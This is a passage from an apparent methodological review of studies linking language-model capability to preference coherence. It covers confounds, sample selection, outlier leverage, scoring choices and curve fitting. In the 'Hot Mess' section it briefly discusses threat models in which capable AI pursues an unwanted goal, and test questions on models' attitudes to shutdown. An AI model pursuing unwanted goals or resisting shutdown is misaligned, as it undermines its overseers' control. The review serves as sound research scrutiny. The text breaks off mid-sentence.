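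In a related check, Wang and colleagues removed every model whose position habit was 200 Elo points or more. On the Quora questions, this removed six models, all run without reasoning, and left 14, of which 11 reason. The correlation weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02) and the rank correlation to −0.43 (p = 0.13). On the GDPval tasks, the same rule left 13 models and a correlation of only −0.25 (p = 0.42). The Quora trend partly remains, but much of the GDPval trend may come from weak models that choose by position.

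The researchers prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model with cyclic preferences incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe how these systems behave. Reasoning is also one of the ways models have become more capable, so holding it fixed removes part of the effect under study. But anyone who wants to know whether larger or better-trained models are more coherent has to separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size and training.

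Comparing closely related models in this sample doesn't separate the effect of capability from the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 scores higher on the index than V3, Claude Opus 4.6 higher than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than Gemini 3 Flash, but in each pair only the higher-scoring model runs with reasoning. The two Llama models both run without reasoning, but their index scores differ by only two points.

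Fitting separate trends for models with and without reasoning would be more informative. Wang and colleagues did this for another finding, tedium aversion. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. A tedium-averse model picks the short version more often when the task is tedious than when it is creative. This tendency grew with capability among the nine models that always reason (r = 0.83, p = 0.01), and less clearly among the nine that never do (r = 0.58, p = 0.10).

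Pooling the two groups also hid opposite trends in the creative tasks. Across all 20 models, the correlation between capability and choosing the short version was −0.03, but Wang and colleagues found that among the reasoning models, the more capable ones tended to choose longer tasks. They report no such split between the groups for cycles.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A leave-one-family-out check shows whether a trend depends on a single family. The researcher refits the trend once for each family, with that family left out. The trend doesn't depend on any one family if the slope stays similar in every refit. If the slope nearly disappears when one family is left out, the trend comes mainly from that family.

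Wang and colleagues ran this check on tedium aversion. The trend was weakest without the Gemini models, when the correlation was 0.49 (p = 0.05) and the rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.11). They still call this a clear trend, which is generous given the rank correlation, though removing three of 20 models would make any result less certain. They don't report the check for cycles or preference strength, so we don't know whether the coherence trend depends on one vendor.

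The average benefit of reasoning in Ajayi and colleagues' results disappears when the GPT-5.4 models are left out. Across the six models they tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 11.3 points on average. Without the three GPT-5.4 models, the average change is −0.9 points: Opus 4.6 gained 4.1, Nemotron-3-Super gained 2.1 and GLM-4.5-Hybrid lost 8.8. The results therefore show a large benefit only for GPT-5.4, and the other three models give little reason to expect one elsewhere. Ajayi and colleagues list the dominance of GPT-5.4 among their configurations as a limitation.

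Passing the check doesn't rule out Simpson's paradox. If the first invented example also had a vendor C with the same figures as A and a vendor D with the same figures as B, removing any one of the four vendors would barely change the falling pooled slope, even though cycles rise with capability within each vendor. The check can reveal a trend that depends on one family, but the researcher has to estimate W to detect a difference that several families share.

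### Vendor profiles

Vendors also differ in what their models are good at, so the choice of capability measure can favour one vendor over another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a large table of benchmark scores. The first component, roughly general capability, accounts for about half of the variation. Models score high on the second if they are good at computer-based office tasks but relatively poor at advanced mathematics and at understanding images or video. The five highest-scoring models on this second component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

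Epoch AI calls this component borderline significant, and the models that score highest and lowest on it date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may have changed since. But even a modest vendor profile can matter if the vendors also differ in coherence. Suppose two vendors each have models with true capabilities of 30, 40 and 50. The first vendor's models all have a cycle probability of 4 per cent and the second's all have 8 per cent, so capability and cycle probability are uncorrelated. If an exam overrates each of the first vendor's models by 10 points and underrates each of the second's by 10, the correlation between exam scores and cycle probability is −0.77. If the exam's bias is reversed, the correlation is +0.77.

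This is unlikely to fully explain the trend Wang and colleagues found, because the trend has the same direction on all seven of their capability measures, both general and coding-based. It could still partly explain why the trend is stronger on some measures than on others.

Models from the same vendor also share habits that have little to do with ability. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models by how often they gave the same unusual short answer. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the sample, the most similar model was a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Relatives do resemble each other, but far from completely, so a model's family is only a rough guide to how it will choose.

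The relationship between two abilities may also differ between vendors. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, with scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten vendors. The pooled correlation was 0.72, but the slopes for individual vendors differed by a factor of five. Chance could account for much of this spread, because there were only three or four models per vendor on average. With that many models and a correlation of 0.72 within each vendor, the standard error of a vendor's slope would be at least two thirds of the slope.

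Amin also reports that vendors' profiles change. Anthropic's models shifted towards coding three times, returning to their usual balance within one release each time, while a shift in DeepSeek's models lasted for four releases. If coherence changes similarly, estimating a single effect per vendor would remove lasting differences between vendors but not temporary shifts. Comparing models of different sizes from the same release would be cleaner, if they all run in the same reasoning mode.

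## How does the selection of models shape the trend?

Researchers can plot only models that vendors have released and still offer, that fit the budget, and that give usable answers. If the missing models differ in coherence from the plotted ones, the trend in the sample can be stronger or weaker than the trend among all the models vendors have trained, or even run in the opposite direction.

### How models enter a sample

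Vendors train more models than they release. Suppose they train 50 weak models and 50 strong ones, and half of each group is coherent, so capability and coherence are unrelated. They withhold the 25 weak, incoherent models because few customers would want them. All the weak models they release are then coherent, but only half of the strong ones are, so coherence appears to fall as capability rises. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. If vendors instead withheld only the strong, incoherent models, coherence would appear to rise with capability. Outsiders can't tell which models were withheld because they can't test them.

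Vendors also withdraw old models. Outsiders then lose access to a closed model, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it. The weakest models in a sample therefore tend to be open. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the three weakest models are open and the three strongest are closed. If closed models are more coherent for some reason other than capability, this makes coherence appear to rise more steeply with capability, and if they are less coherent, less steeply. The team warns that new runs may give different results because models and their hosting services change. It has published the models' responses, so others can still analyse them after a vendor withdraws a model.

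Researchers then choose from the models they can easily access. Wang and colleagues ran all their tests for about $800 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many vendors' models, and had no access to base models. The one base model that Ajayi and colleagues tested had by far the lowest strict monotonicity in their study. Base models also tend to do worse on tests than the assistants built from them, so a sample without base models may understate how much coherence rises with capability.

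Some methods further limit which models a study can include. According to the abstract on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan and Foster infer preferences from logit scores, the raw numbers from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. A study that needs these scores has to leave out any model whose vendor withholds them. If vendors withhold them mainly for their strongest models, the sample loses its most capable models. Cost can also exclude these models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models but left out the latest frontier models because of the expense.

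Finally, some models give unusable answers. A weak model may ramble instead of picking A or B, and a cautious one may refuse to choose. If the weak models that ramble would also have formed the most cycles, dropping them makes coherence appear to improve less with capability than it really does. Dropping only the unusable answers can have a similar effect, because a model may ramble most on the comparisons that are hardest for it, leaving its score based on the easier ones.

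Zhou and Ackerman count each unusable answer as half a vote for each option, which can bias a trend in the opposite direction. A model with firm preferences and poor formatting then looks indifferent. If weaker models format their answers worse, preference strength appears to rise more steeply with capability than it does.

### Excluding models because of their answers

Mazeika and colleagues excluded some models from their study of how models value money over time. They gave each model a choice between $1,000 now and another amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and estimated the delayed amount that the model valued the same as the $1,000. For example, a model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year values money a year away at half its face value. Repeating this for several delays gives a discount curve.

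The team fitted two standard shapes to each curve. In exponential discounting, value falls by the same percentage with each month of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, it falls quickly at first and then more slowly, which is how people tend to discount. As MMLU accuracy rises, the hyperbolic shape fits better and the exponential shape fits worse.

The main analysis leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, because a curve fitted to erratic answers means little. But the researchers are plotting how well a simple curve fits each model's answers, and it would probably fit the excluded models worst. Leaving them out hides part of the improvement with capability if most of them were weak, and makes the improvement look more regular than it is if several were strong.

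Excluding models because of their capability is safer. Suppose there are eight models, two at each of four capability values, with these cycle probabilities in per cent:

| Capability | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Second model | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

With all the models included, the slope is −0.2 and the correlation is −0.60. Without the two weakest models, the correlation weakens to −0.48 but the slope is still −0.2. If the researcher instead excludes the three models with cycle probabilities above 9 per cent, the correlation is almost the same, at −0.47, but the slope shrinks by about half, to −0.09. This removes a high-cycle model from every capability value except the highest, so the weaker models that remain are unusually coherent for their capability.

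### The position-bias filter

Wang and colleagues ran a check that drops every model with a position habit of 200 Elo points or more. Strong position habits add cycles, so this comes close to excluding models because of their coherence scores. The table gives the correlations between the Intelligence Index and log cycle probability, with intervals that treat the models as independent.

| Sample | Models | Pearson r | Spearman ρ | 95% interval for r |
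|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.86 to −0.32 |
| Quora, filtered | 14 | −0.60 | −0.43 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| GDPval, all models | 20 | about −0.6 (estimate) | – | about −0.8 to −0.2 |
| GDPval, filtered | 13 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.70 to 0.35 |

The unfiltered GDPval value is an estimate based on the Coding Index, which correlates at −0.62 with log cycle probability. Because the Coding Index and the Intelligence Index correlate at 0.97 across the 20 models, the Intelligence Index's correlation with log cycle probability must lie between about −0.42 and −0.79, and it is probably close to −0.6.

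The filter removes Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Sonnet 4.5 from both samples. It also removes DeepSeek V3 and Sonnet 4.6 from the Quora sample, and Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash from the GDPval sample. The lists differ because a model's position habit depends on the task. DeepSeek V3's habit is 374 points on Quora but only 5 on GDPval. The lists also depend on the exact cut-off, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is removed from the Quora sample at 200 points, while Sonnet 4.6 stays in the GDPval sample at 196.

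Dropping six of the 20 models at random would leave the Quora correlation between about −0.56 and −0.76 roughly two times in three, so a change to −0.60 is unremarkable. For GDPval, starting from a correlation of −0.6, dropping seven models at random would usually leave a correlation between −0.45 and −0.71. The filtered value of −0.25 is well outside that range, so the models with strong position habits probably contributed a good deal to the GDPval trend.

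The filtered GDPval result is too imprecise to show whether the remaining models have a trend. Its interval, from −0.70 to 0.35, includes both zero and −0.6.

Wang and colleagues count cycles caused by position as incoherence, but Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model that always picks option A is expressing indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled A, but it preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000, regardless of the order. Across a wide range of models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

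If that interpretation is right, some of the cycles Wang and colleagues count aren't signs of incoherence. Someone who likes three desserts equally and always takes the one on the left may produce a cycle, but hasn't contradicted themselves about which dessert is best.

Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the most extreme habits, though. On GDPval, Llama 3.3 70B's habit is worth 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive tasks. A habit that strong can override large preferences as well as break ties. The resulting cycles matter for predicting the model's choices, but they are weak evidence of whether it has a consistent underlying ranking of tasks, because position decides most of its choices.

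Correcting for position habits makes it unnecessary to drop models. Wang and colleagues' measure of preference strength already includes this correction, and it still rises with the capability index on GDPval across all 20 models. Position habits are therefore unlikely to explain everything that changes with capability on those tasks.

### Restriction of range

A correlation depends on how widely the models' capability values are spread. If researchers select models by capability alone, the expected correlation in their sample is

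r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation in the full set of models, and u is the standard deviation of capability in the sample divided by the standard deviation in the full set. If r is 0.67 and the sample has half the spread, then u is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.335 / 0.814, or about 0.41. A sample with one and a half times the spread would give 0.80, so deliberately choosing very weak and very strong models makes the correlation stronger.

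The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter around it is the same at every level of capability, and that coherence played no part in the selection. Under these assumptions, the selection doesn't change the expected slope, so slopes are better than correlations for comparing studies with different ranges of capability, as long as the studies use the same coherence score and capability axis.

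The ten highest-scoring models in Wang and colleagues' sample range from 37 to 57 on the Intelligence Index. Their standard deviation is 6.9, compared with 15.0 for all 20 models. If the full sample's correlation of −0.67 were exactly right, the formula would predict a correlation of only about −0.39 among those ten. A study of ten such models would get a significant result only about one time in five, so a team that tested only capable models could easily find no significant trend even if the one Wang and colleagues report is real.

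However, restriction of range doesn't explain the weak GDPval correlation after filtering. The filter removed models from different parts of the capability range, and the standard deviation fell only from 15.0 to 14.2.

Zhou and Ackerman's results show how little coherence can vary in a sample of recent models. They tested whether a model writes better when success brings about an outcome it prefers, and found that it doesn't. Before that, they fitted a utility function to each model's choices in four subject areas and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs. All seven models ran without reasoning.

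| Model | Religions | Animals | Countries | Policies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.976 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.977 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.983 | 0.959 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.983 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
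| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.956 |

The highest and lowest models differ by only 2.2 percentage points in average utility-model accuracy, and Qwen3.5 9B scores slightly higher than the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Some of the variation is noise. Zhou and Ackerman tested each function on about 460 to 700 pairs per subject, so the averages of seven equally coherent models would still have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, compared with the actual 0.9 points.

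The options also help explain the high scores. In three of the subject areas, the options include the number of people or animals saved, so many comparisons are between a large number and a small one. Average accuracy is 0.986 for religions, where the numbers go up to 1,000, and 0.921 for policies, which have no such numbers. Easy comparisons raise every model's score and leave less room for differences between models.

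Zhou and Ackerman also required an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every subject area before they used a model's preferences in the main experiment, and every model passed. If they had dropped a weak model for failing, the table would have understated how much the models vary, because they would have been selecting on coherence itself.

### A few very weak models

One very weak model can create nearly all of a trend. Suppose six models have exam marks of 78, 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88 and cycle probabilities of 2, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 2 per cent. The correlation is zero. Adding a seventh model with a mark of 30 and a cycle probability of 14 per cent changes it to −0.97, with a p-value below 0.001. The rank correlation is only −0.39, because the ranking of the other six by exam mark is still unrelated to their cycle probabilities.

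Leverage measures how much a point's horizontal position allows it to pull on the fitted line:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of models, x is the capability of the model in question, x̄ is the average capability, and the sum runs over all the models. The average leverage is 2/n, and a common rule is to look closely at any model with more than twice that. The weak model in the example has a leverage of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, so the line passes almost exactly through its point.

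A data point can have high leverage and still be correct. The seventh model does form more cycles, which is some evidence that very weak models are less coherent. But the example gives no reason to expect coherence to improve from a mark of 78 to a mark of 88, or beyond.

No model in Wang and colleagues' full sample has more than twice the average leverage, a threshold of 0.20. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, has a leverage of 0.17. The Quora filter removes the next two weakest models, which helps raise Llama 3.1 8B's leverage to 0.31, above the new threshold of 0.29. The remaining trend may therefore depend heavily on this one model. That would fit with the gap between the filtered Pearson correlation of −0.60 and the rank correlation of −0.43, although noise could also produce such a gap. The GDPval filter removes Llama 3.1 8B, which may be one reason why filtering weakens the trend less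 on Quora than on GDPval. Refitting the Quora trend to the other 13 models would show how much it depends on Llama 3.1 8B.

A trend can also depend on several weak models together. In Mazeika and colleagues' list, seven of the 33 models are 3-billion-parameter versions or smaller, and the smallest has half a billion. Removing only one of them at a time might barely change the trend line, because the other six would still affect the fit. A researcher would have to remove all seven and refit the line to see whether the trend continues among the larger models. This is worth checking because Zhou and Ackerman's narrow range of scores raises the possibility that utility-model accuracy rises steeply among very weak models and then levels off.

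## Can the scoring and the fitted curve change the conclusion?

Two researchers can report different trends for the same models, because each has to choose how to score the answers and what line or curve to fit to the scores.

### Four scores for three models

Ajayi and colleagues scored their models in several ways. The table shows four of the scores for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off.

| Score | Nano | Mini | Standard | Change with size |
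|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-ladder accuracy | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% | Rises |
| Significant ordered trends | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% | Falls |
| Strict monotonicity | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% | Peaks at Mini |
| Isotonic fit (R²) | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.880 | Peaks at Mini |

Larger models appear more coherent in the top row and less coherent in the next row.

**Within-ladder accuracy** is how often a model picks the better of two versions of a statement when comparing them directly. A model can do well just by understanding which version is better, so this tests reading more than coherence. Standard leads Mini by about 25 answers out of 4,200. The choice of ladders may favor Standard, because the ladders had to match GPT-5.5's judgments almost perfectly, and Standard, a close relative of GPT-5.5, is likely to judge them the same way.

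**Significant ordered trends** is the share of series with a p-value below 0.05 on the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. The test uses the 20 individual answers for each version to check whether the model chooses the ladder's statement more often as the statement improves, by more than chance would explain. A model that picks the ladder's statement 20 times out of 20 at every step fails this test because its choices show no trend, but it passes strict monotonicity, which allows equal counts. Opus 4.6's choices hardly change from step to step. With reasoning on, it has the highest strict monotonicity of the 16 configurations (80.1 per cent) and the smallest share of significant trends (58.0 per cent). Across all 16, configurations that do well on one score tend to do badly on the other (the correlation is about −0.54).

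**Isotonic fit** penalises small reversals less than strict monotonicity does. Isotonic regression considers only curves that never change direction and finds the one closest to the seven results. R² is the share of the variation that this curve captures. If a model chooses the seven versions 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times, the series fails strict monotonicity because of the drop from 10 to 9, but its isotonic R² is 0.997. GLM-4.5 Base has the lowest strict monotonicity in the study and the second-highest isotonic fit. Its results come from internal probabilities instead of counts, so two neighbouring versions almost never tie, and even a tiny drop makes the series fail.

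Random variation can also make a model fail strict monotonicity. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing the ladder's statement rises by 10 points per step, from 20 to 80 per cent, and its 20 answers at each step are independent. Each step has roughly a one-in-five chance of showing a drop, so at best only about a quarter of such series would pass, even though the model's preferences are perfectly ordered. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. But the 20 answers at each step are then nearly identical and not independent, so trends may too easily come out as significant in the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.

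Even one statistical test can rank two models in either order, depending on which of its results is compared. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a model that predicts choices from a statement's position on the ladder and from the outside statement it competes with. They tested it on choices they had held back, then shuffled the positions 200 times to see how well it would do if position carried no information. Position helped significantly on 99 per cent of ladders for GLM-4.5 Base and on 85 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But the fitted model predicted Opus's choices much better, with an AUC of 96.1 per cent, compared with 79.4 per cent for the base model. AUC is the chance that the fitted model gives a higher probability to a case where the ladder's statement won than to one where it lost. Opus can score lower on the first measure and higher on the second because much of its behaviour depends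 on the outside statement, which the fitted model also uses.

A score's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that every model got the maximum score for monotonicity, while strict monotonicity averages 59.5 per cent in Ajayi and colleagues' study. Both tests check whether models prefer better options, but the portfolio test uses simpler choices.

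Strict monotonicity comes closest to the principle that Ajayi and colleagues test, and they explain why they made it their main measure. But their results for GPT-5.4 don't support a general claim about whether coherence rises with size. The larger models are better at recognising an improvement, but their comparisons with other statements don't consistently reflect this.

### Bias and variance in *The Hot Mess of AI*

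Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. One of them, Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents are less coherent. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

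The new study used measured errors instead of opinions. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and used Gemma 3 and Llama 3 to check the effect of size further. The tasks included exam questions from GPQA and MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the exam questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and made three attempts with each, so the variance includes both the effect of changing the examples and random variation.

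On the exams, models could give a probability for each answer option. The main score splits the average cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, into two parts:

average cross-entropy = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's set of probabilities in one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over all attempts. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the bias, the second is the variance, and error-incoherence is the variance divided by the sum of the two.

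This score depends on a constant the researchers chose. An attempt that gives the right answer a probability of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so they add 10⁻¹² to every probability, which makes the penalty about 27.6. Adding 10⁻⁶ instead would have roughly halved it. They found the same general pattern with the Brier score, which is based on squared differences and needs no such constant, so the constant is unlikely to be responsible for the main results.

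The most consistent finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held in every task and for every model.

The results for size are mixed. The researchers sorted questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. On questions with short reasoning, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell with size. On those with the longest reasoning, bias fell faster, so error-incoherence rose. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

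The grouping might contribute to this pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model probably reasons longest about questions on which it is unsure, and its answers vary most on those questions. Smaller models may be unsure about different questions. Sorting by the largest model's reasoning length could therefore raise that model's variance in the hardest group and lower it in the easiest, which would make error-incoherence appear to rise with size on hard questions and fall on easy ones. Hägele and colleagues found that reasoning lengths are correlated across model sizes, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers could check by sorting the questions by the reasoning length of a model that isn't in the plot.

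In the artificial task, the team trained small models on 20,000 example paths to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Each model then chose 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the team measured how far from the lowest point it ended up. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so their errors were more incoherent. This is the cleanest evidence of an effect of size, because the models had the same training data and task, but their behaviour is very different from that of commercial language models.

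### When a ratio rises although both parts fall

Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Large model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The larger model has half the variance, yet its error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.67 because its squared bias fell even more. It would therefore appear better than the smaller model on a plot of variance but worse on a plot of error-incoherence. Error-incoherence can also improve while a model gets worse. If squared bias rose from 0.05 to 0.20 and variance from 0.05 to 0.10, error-incoherence would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 even though variance doubled.

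The same point holds along a whole scaling curve. If squared bias shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵇ as the number of parameters N grows, and variance shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵛ, then

variance / squared bias ∝ Nᵇ⁻ᵛ

Error-incoherence therefore rises with size whenever b is larger than v, however quickly the variance itself falls.

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, as in the earlier example of ten runs. If the probability of failure is f, the total error is f and the variance is f(1 − f). Dividing the variance by the total error gives 1 − f, which is the pass rate.

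When a model is scored on many tests, the change in error-incoherence depends on which tests it improves on. Suppose a model always fails test A and fails test B 20 per cent of the time. Its average error is 0.60 and its average variance is 0.08, so its error-incoherence is about 0.13. If training halves both failure rates, error-incoherence rises to about 0.57. If training instead eliminates the failures on test B and leaves test A unchanged, error-incoherence falls to 0, because the only remaining failure happens every time. Average error falls in both cases. Hägele and colleagues score SWE-bench by individual software tests, so a trend in error-incoherence there could reflect which tests became easier, without any broader change in how consistently the model behaves.

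Mistakes in an exam's answer key would have a similar effect. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key is always right, but if it is wrong on a few easy questions, a very capable model will give the same correct answer every time and the score will count this as pure bias. As the model's real errors disappear, these false errors make up a larger share of the total, so error-incoherence falls. This could account for part of the fall on easy questions, though nobody has measured how much.

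The ratio also depends on how people use a model. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance were each 0.10, averaging ten attempts would reduce error-incoherence from 0.50 to about 0.09 without any change to the model.

The ratio is still useful for judging whether the remaining errors tend to go in the same direction. The variance is the right number to plot for the total amount of erratic behaviour, and a study that shows squared bias and variance separately lets readers see both.

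### The dispute over the abstract

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but they emphasise that larger models are more incoherent in several settings and conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. RobertM, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this emphasises a minority of the results. He thinks coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group, and he thinks the rising slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

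He also objects to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one that can't pursue a goal, but a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence close to 1 even though it is almost perfectly reliable. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as completely coherent. The small models in the artificial task had high bias because they couldn't follow the procedure, so he sees no reason to compare them with a capable system that pursues an unwanted goal.

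Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of the evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments. Error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's summary figure, and the third is mixed. He accepted the example of the very reliable model and considered it good news, because any unwanted goal it pursued would probably change from one attempt to the next. In his view, AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but don't deliberately try to change its make-up, so greater reliability needn't make the remaining errors more consistent.

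RobertM has the stronger case on how size affects language models, because the only setting that tests language models themselves gave mixed results. The two settings with clear results are the survey of opinions and the tiny models trained on the artificial task. Sohl-Dickstein is right, however, that these results don't support the view that scale reliably makes errors more consistent, but they also don't show that larger models are more incoherent.

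The team changed its language after the exchange. Another author wrote that "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, the team uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The version of the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also uses the new term.

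A further LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors. Hard questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more varied errors, so Hägele and colleagues split the 30 attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors were more incoherent in the longer one. The critique suggests that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The difference would then come from the questions and would reveal little about the models. This explanation is plausible for multiple-choice exams but less so for software repairs, which have no answer options and where errors were also more incoherent when models took more actions.

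### Raw and logged cycle rates

Wang and colleagues correlated capability with the logarithm of cycle probability. A logarithmic scale shows equal ratios as equal distances, so a drop from 16 to 8 per cent counts the same as a drop from 2 to 1 per cent. On the raw scale, the first drop counts eight times as much.

The table shows two invented sets of five models, with capabilities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.

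| Cycle probabilities, from least to most capable | Pearson, raw | Pearson, logged | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 8, 4, 2, 1% | −0.93 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 20, 1, 0.1, 0.5, 2% | −0.67 | −0.43 | −0.30 |

In the top row, the probability of a cycle halves with every 10 points of capability, so the logged values lie exactly on a straight line and the raw values lie on a curve. At a capability of 60, the line fitted to the logged values predicts a cycle probability of 0.5 per cent, while a straight line fitted to the raw values predicts a negative one.

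In the bottom row, the raw correlation comes mostly from the weakest model. Taking logarithms reduces that model's influence and gives more weight to differences among the other four, whose cycle rates mostly rise with capability. Both versions are valid, the raw one for estimating how many contradictions a user will meet and the logged one for testing whether each gain in capability removes a similar fraction of them.

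Taking logarithms doesn't change the Spearman correlation, because it doesn't change the order of the values. Wang and colleagues' Spearman correlation for the Quora questions, −0.65, is close to their Pearson correlation of −0.67, so their overall conclusion doesn't depend on the logarithm. The logarithm may matter more for the 14 models left after they removed those with strong position habits, because the two correlations are further apart there.

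A logarithmic scale also magnifies noise in the lowest rates, so a few triples can make leading models look very different. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) had GPT-5.1 choose between scenarios about schooling in 10,296 pairs, ten times each, and found 22 cycles in 10,000 random triples, a rate of 0.22 per cent. If the triples were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.33 per cent, so the top would be 2.4 times the bottom. For a model with 1,000 cycles in 10,000 triples, the top would be only about 1.1 times the bottom.

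A model with no cycles is a special problem because zero has no logarithm. Each of Wang and colleagues' models had 2,400 triples, so one cycle is a rate of about 0.04 per cent. A researcher could count such a model as having half a cycle, or a hundredth of one, but the two choices put its point at very different heights. Dropping the model would be worse, since it would exclude a model for being the most coherent.

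### Floors and ceilings

Scores with a maximum can't keep rising in a straight line. A line through the three within-ladder accuracies for GPT-5.4 predicts 100.9 per cent for a model one size larger than Standard. One way to avoid this is to fit the line to the log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the accuracy as a fraction. The log-odds have no upper limit, and converting the fitted line back to accuracy gives a curve that flattens as it approaches 100 per cent. For the same three models, this curve predicts 99.6 per cent at the next size.

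The change of scale also affects what counts as a large improvement. The error rate fell from 4.2 per cent for Nano to 1.6 for Mini and 1.0 for Standard, so the second step removed more than a third of the remaining errors. Measured by accuracy, improvement appears to level off, with a gain of 2.6 points from Nano to Mini and only 0.6 from Mini to Standard.

Coherence might also level off before it is perfect, and this is hard to see in advance. Suppose five models with capabilities from 10 to 50 have cycle probabilities of 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2 per cent. These values follow a curve that falls towards a floor of 1 per cent. A straight line through the logged values has no floor, but it fits almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.996. The line and the curve nearly agree on these five models, but for a future model with a capability of 100, the line predicts a cycle probability of about 0.13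 per cent, while the true curve gives 1.03 per cent, about eight times as high.

A curve with a floor has an extra parameter, the height of the floor, which a small sample can't determine well. With 20 models and noisy scores, many floors will fit about equally well, including zero. The data can still support the claim that cycles become rarer across the range tested, since every plausible curve falls there, but they can't show whether cycles will disappear.

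### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Pass-or-fail scores can make gradual improvement look sudden. A series in Ajayi and colleagues' test has six steps from one version to the next, and a drop at any step fails it. If each step avoids a drop with probability q, independently of the others, the series passes with probability q⁶:

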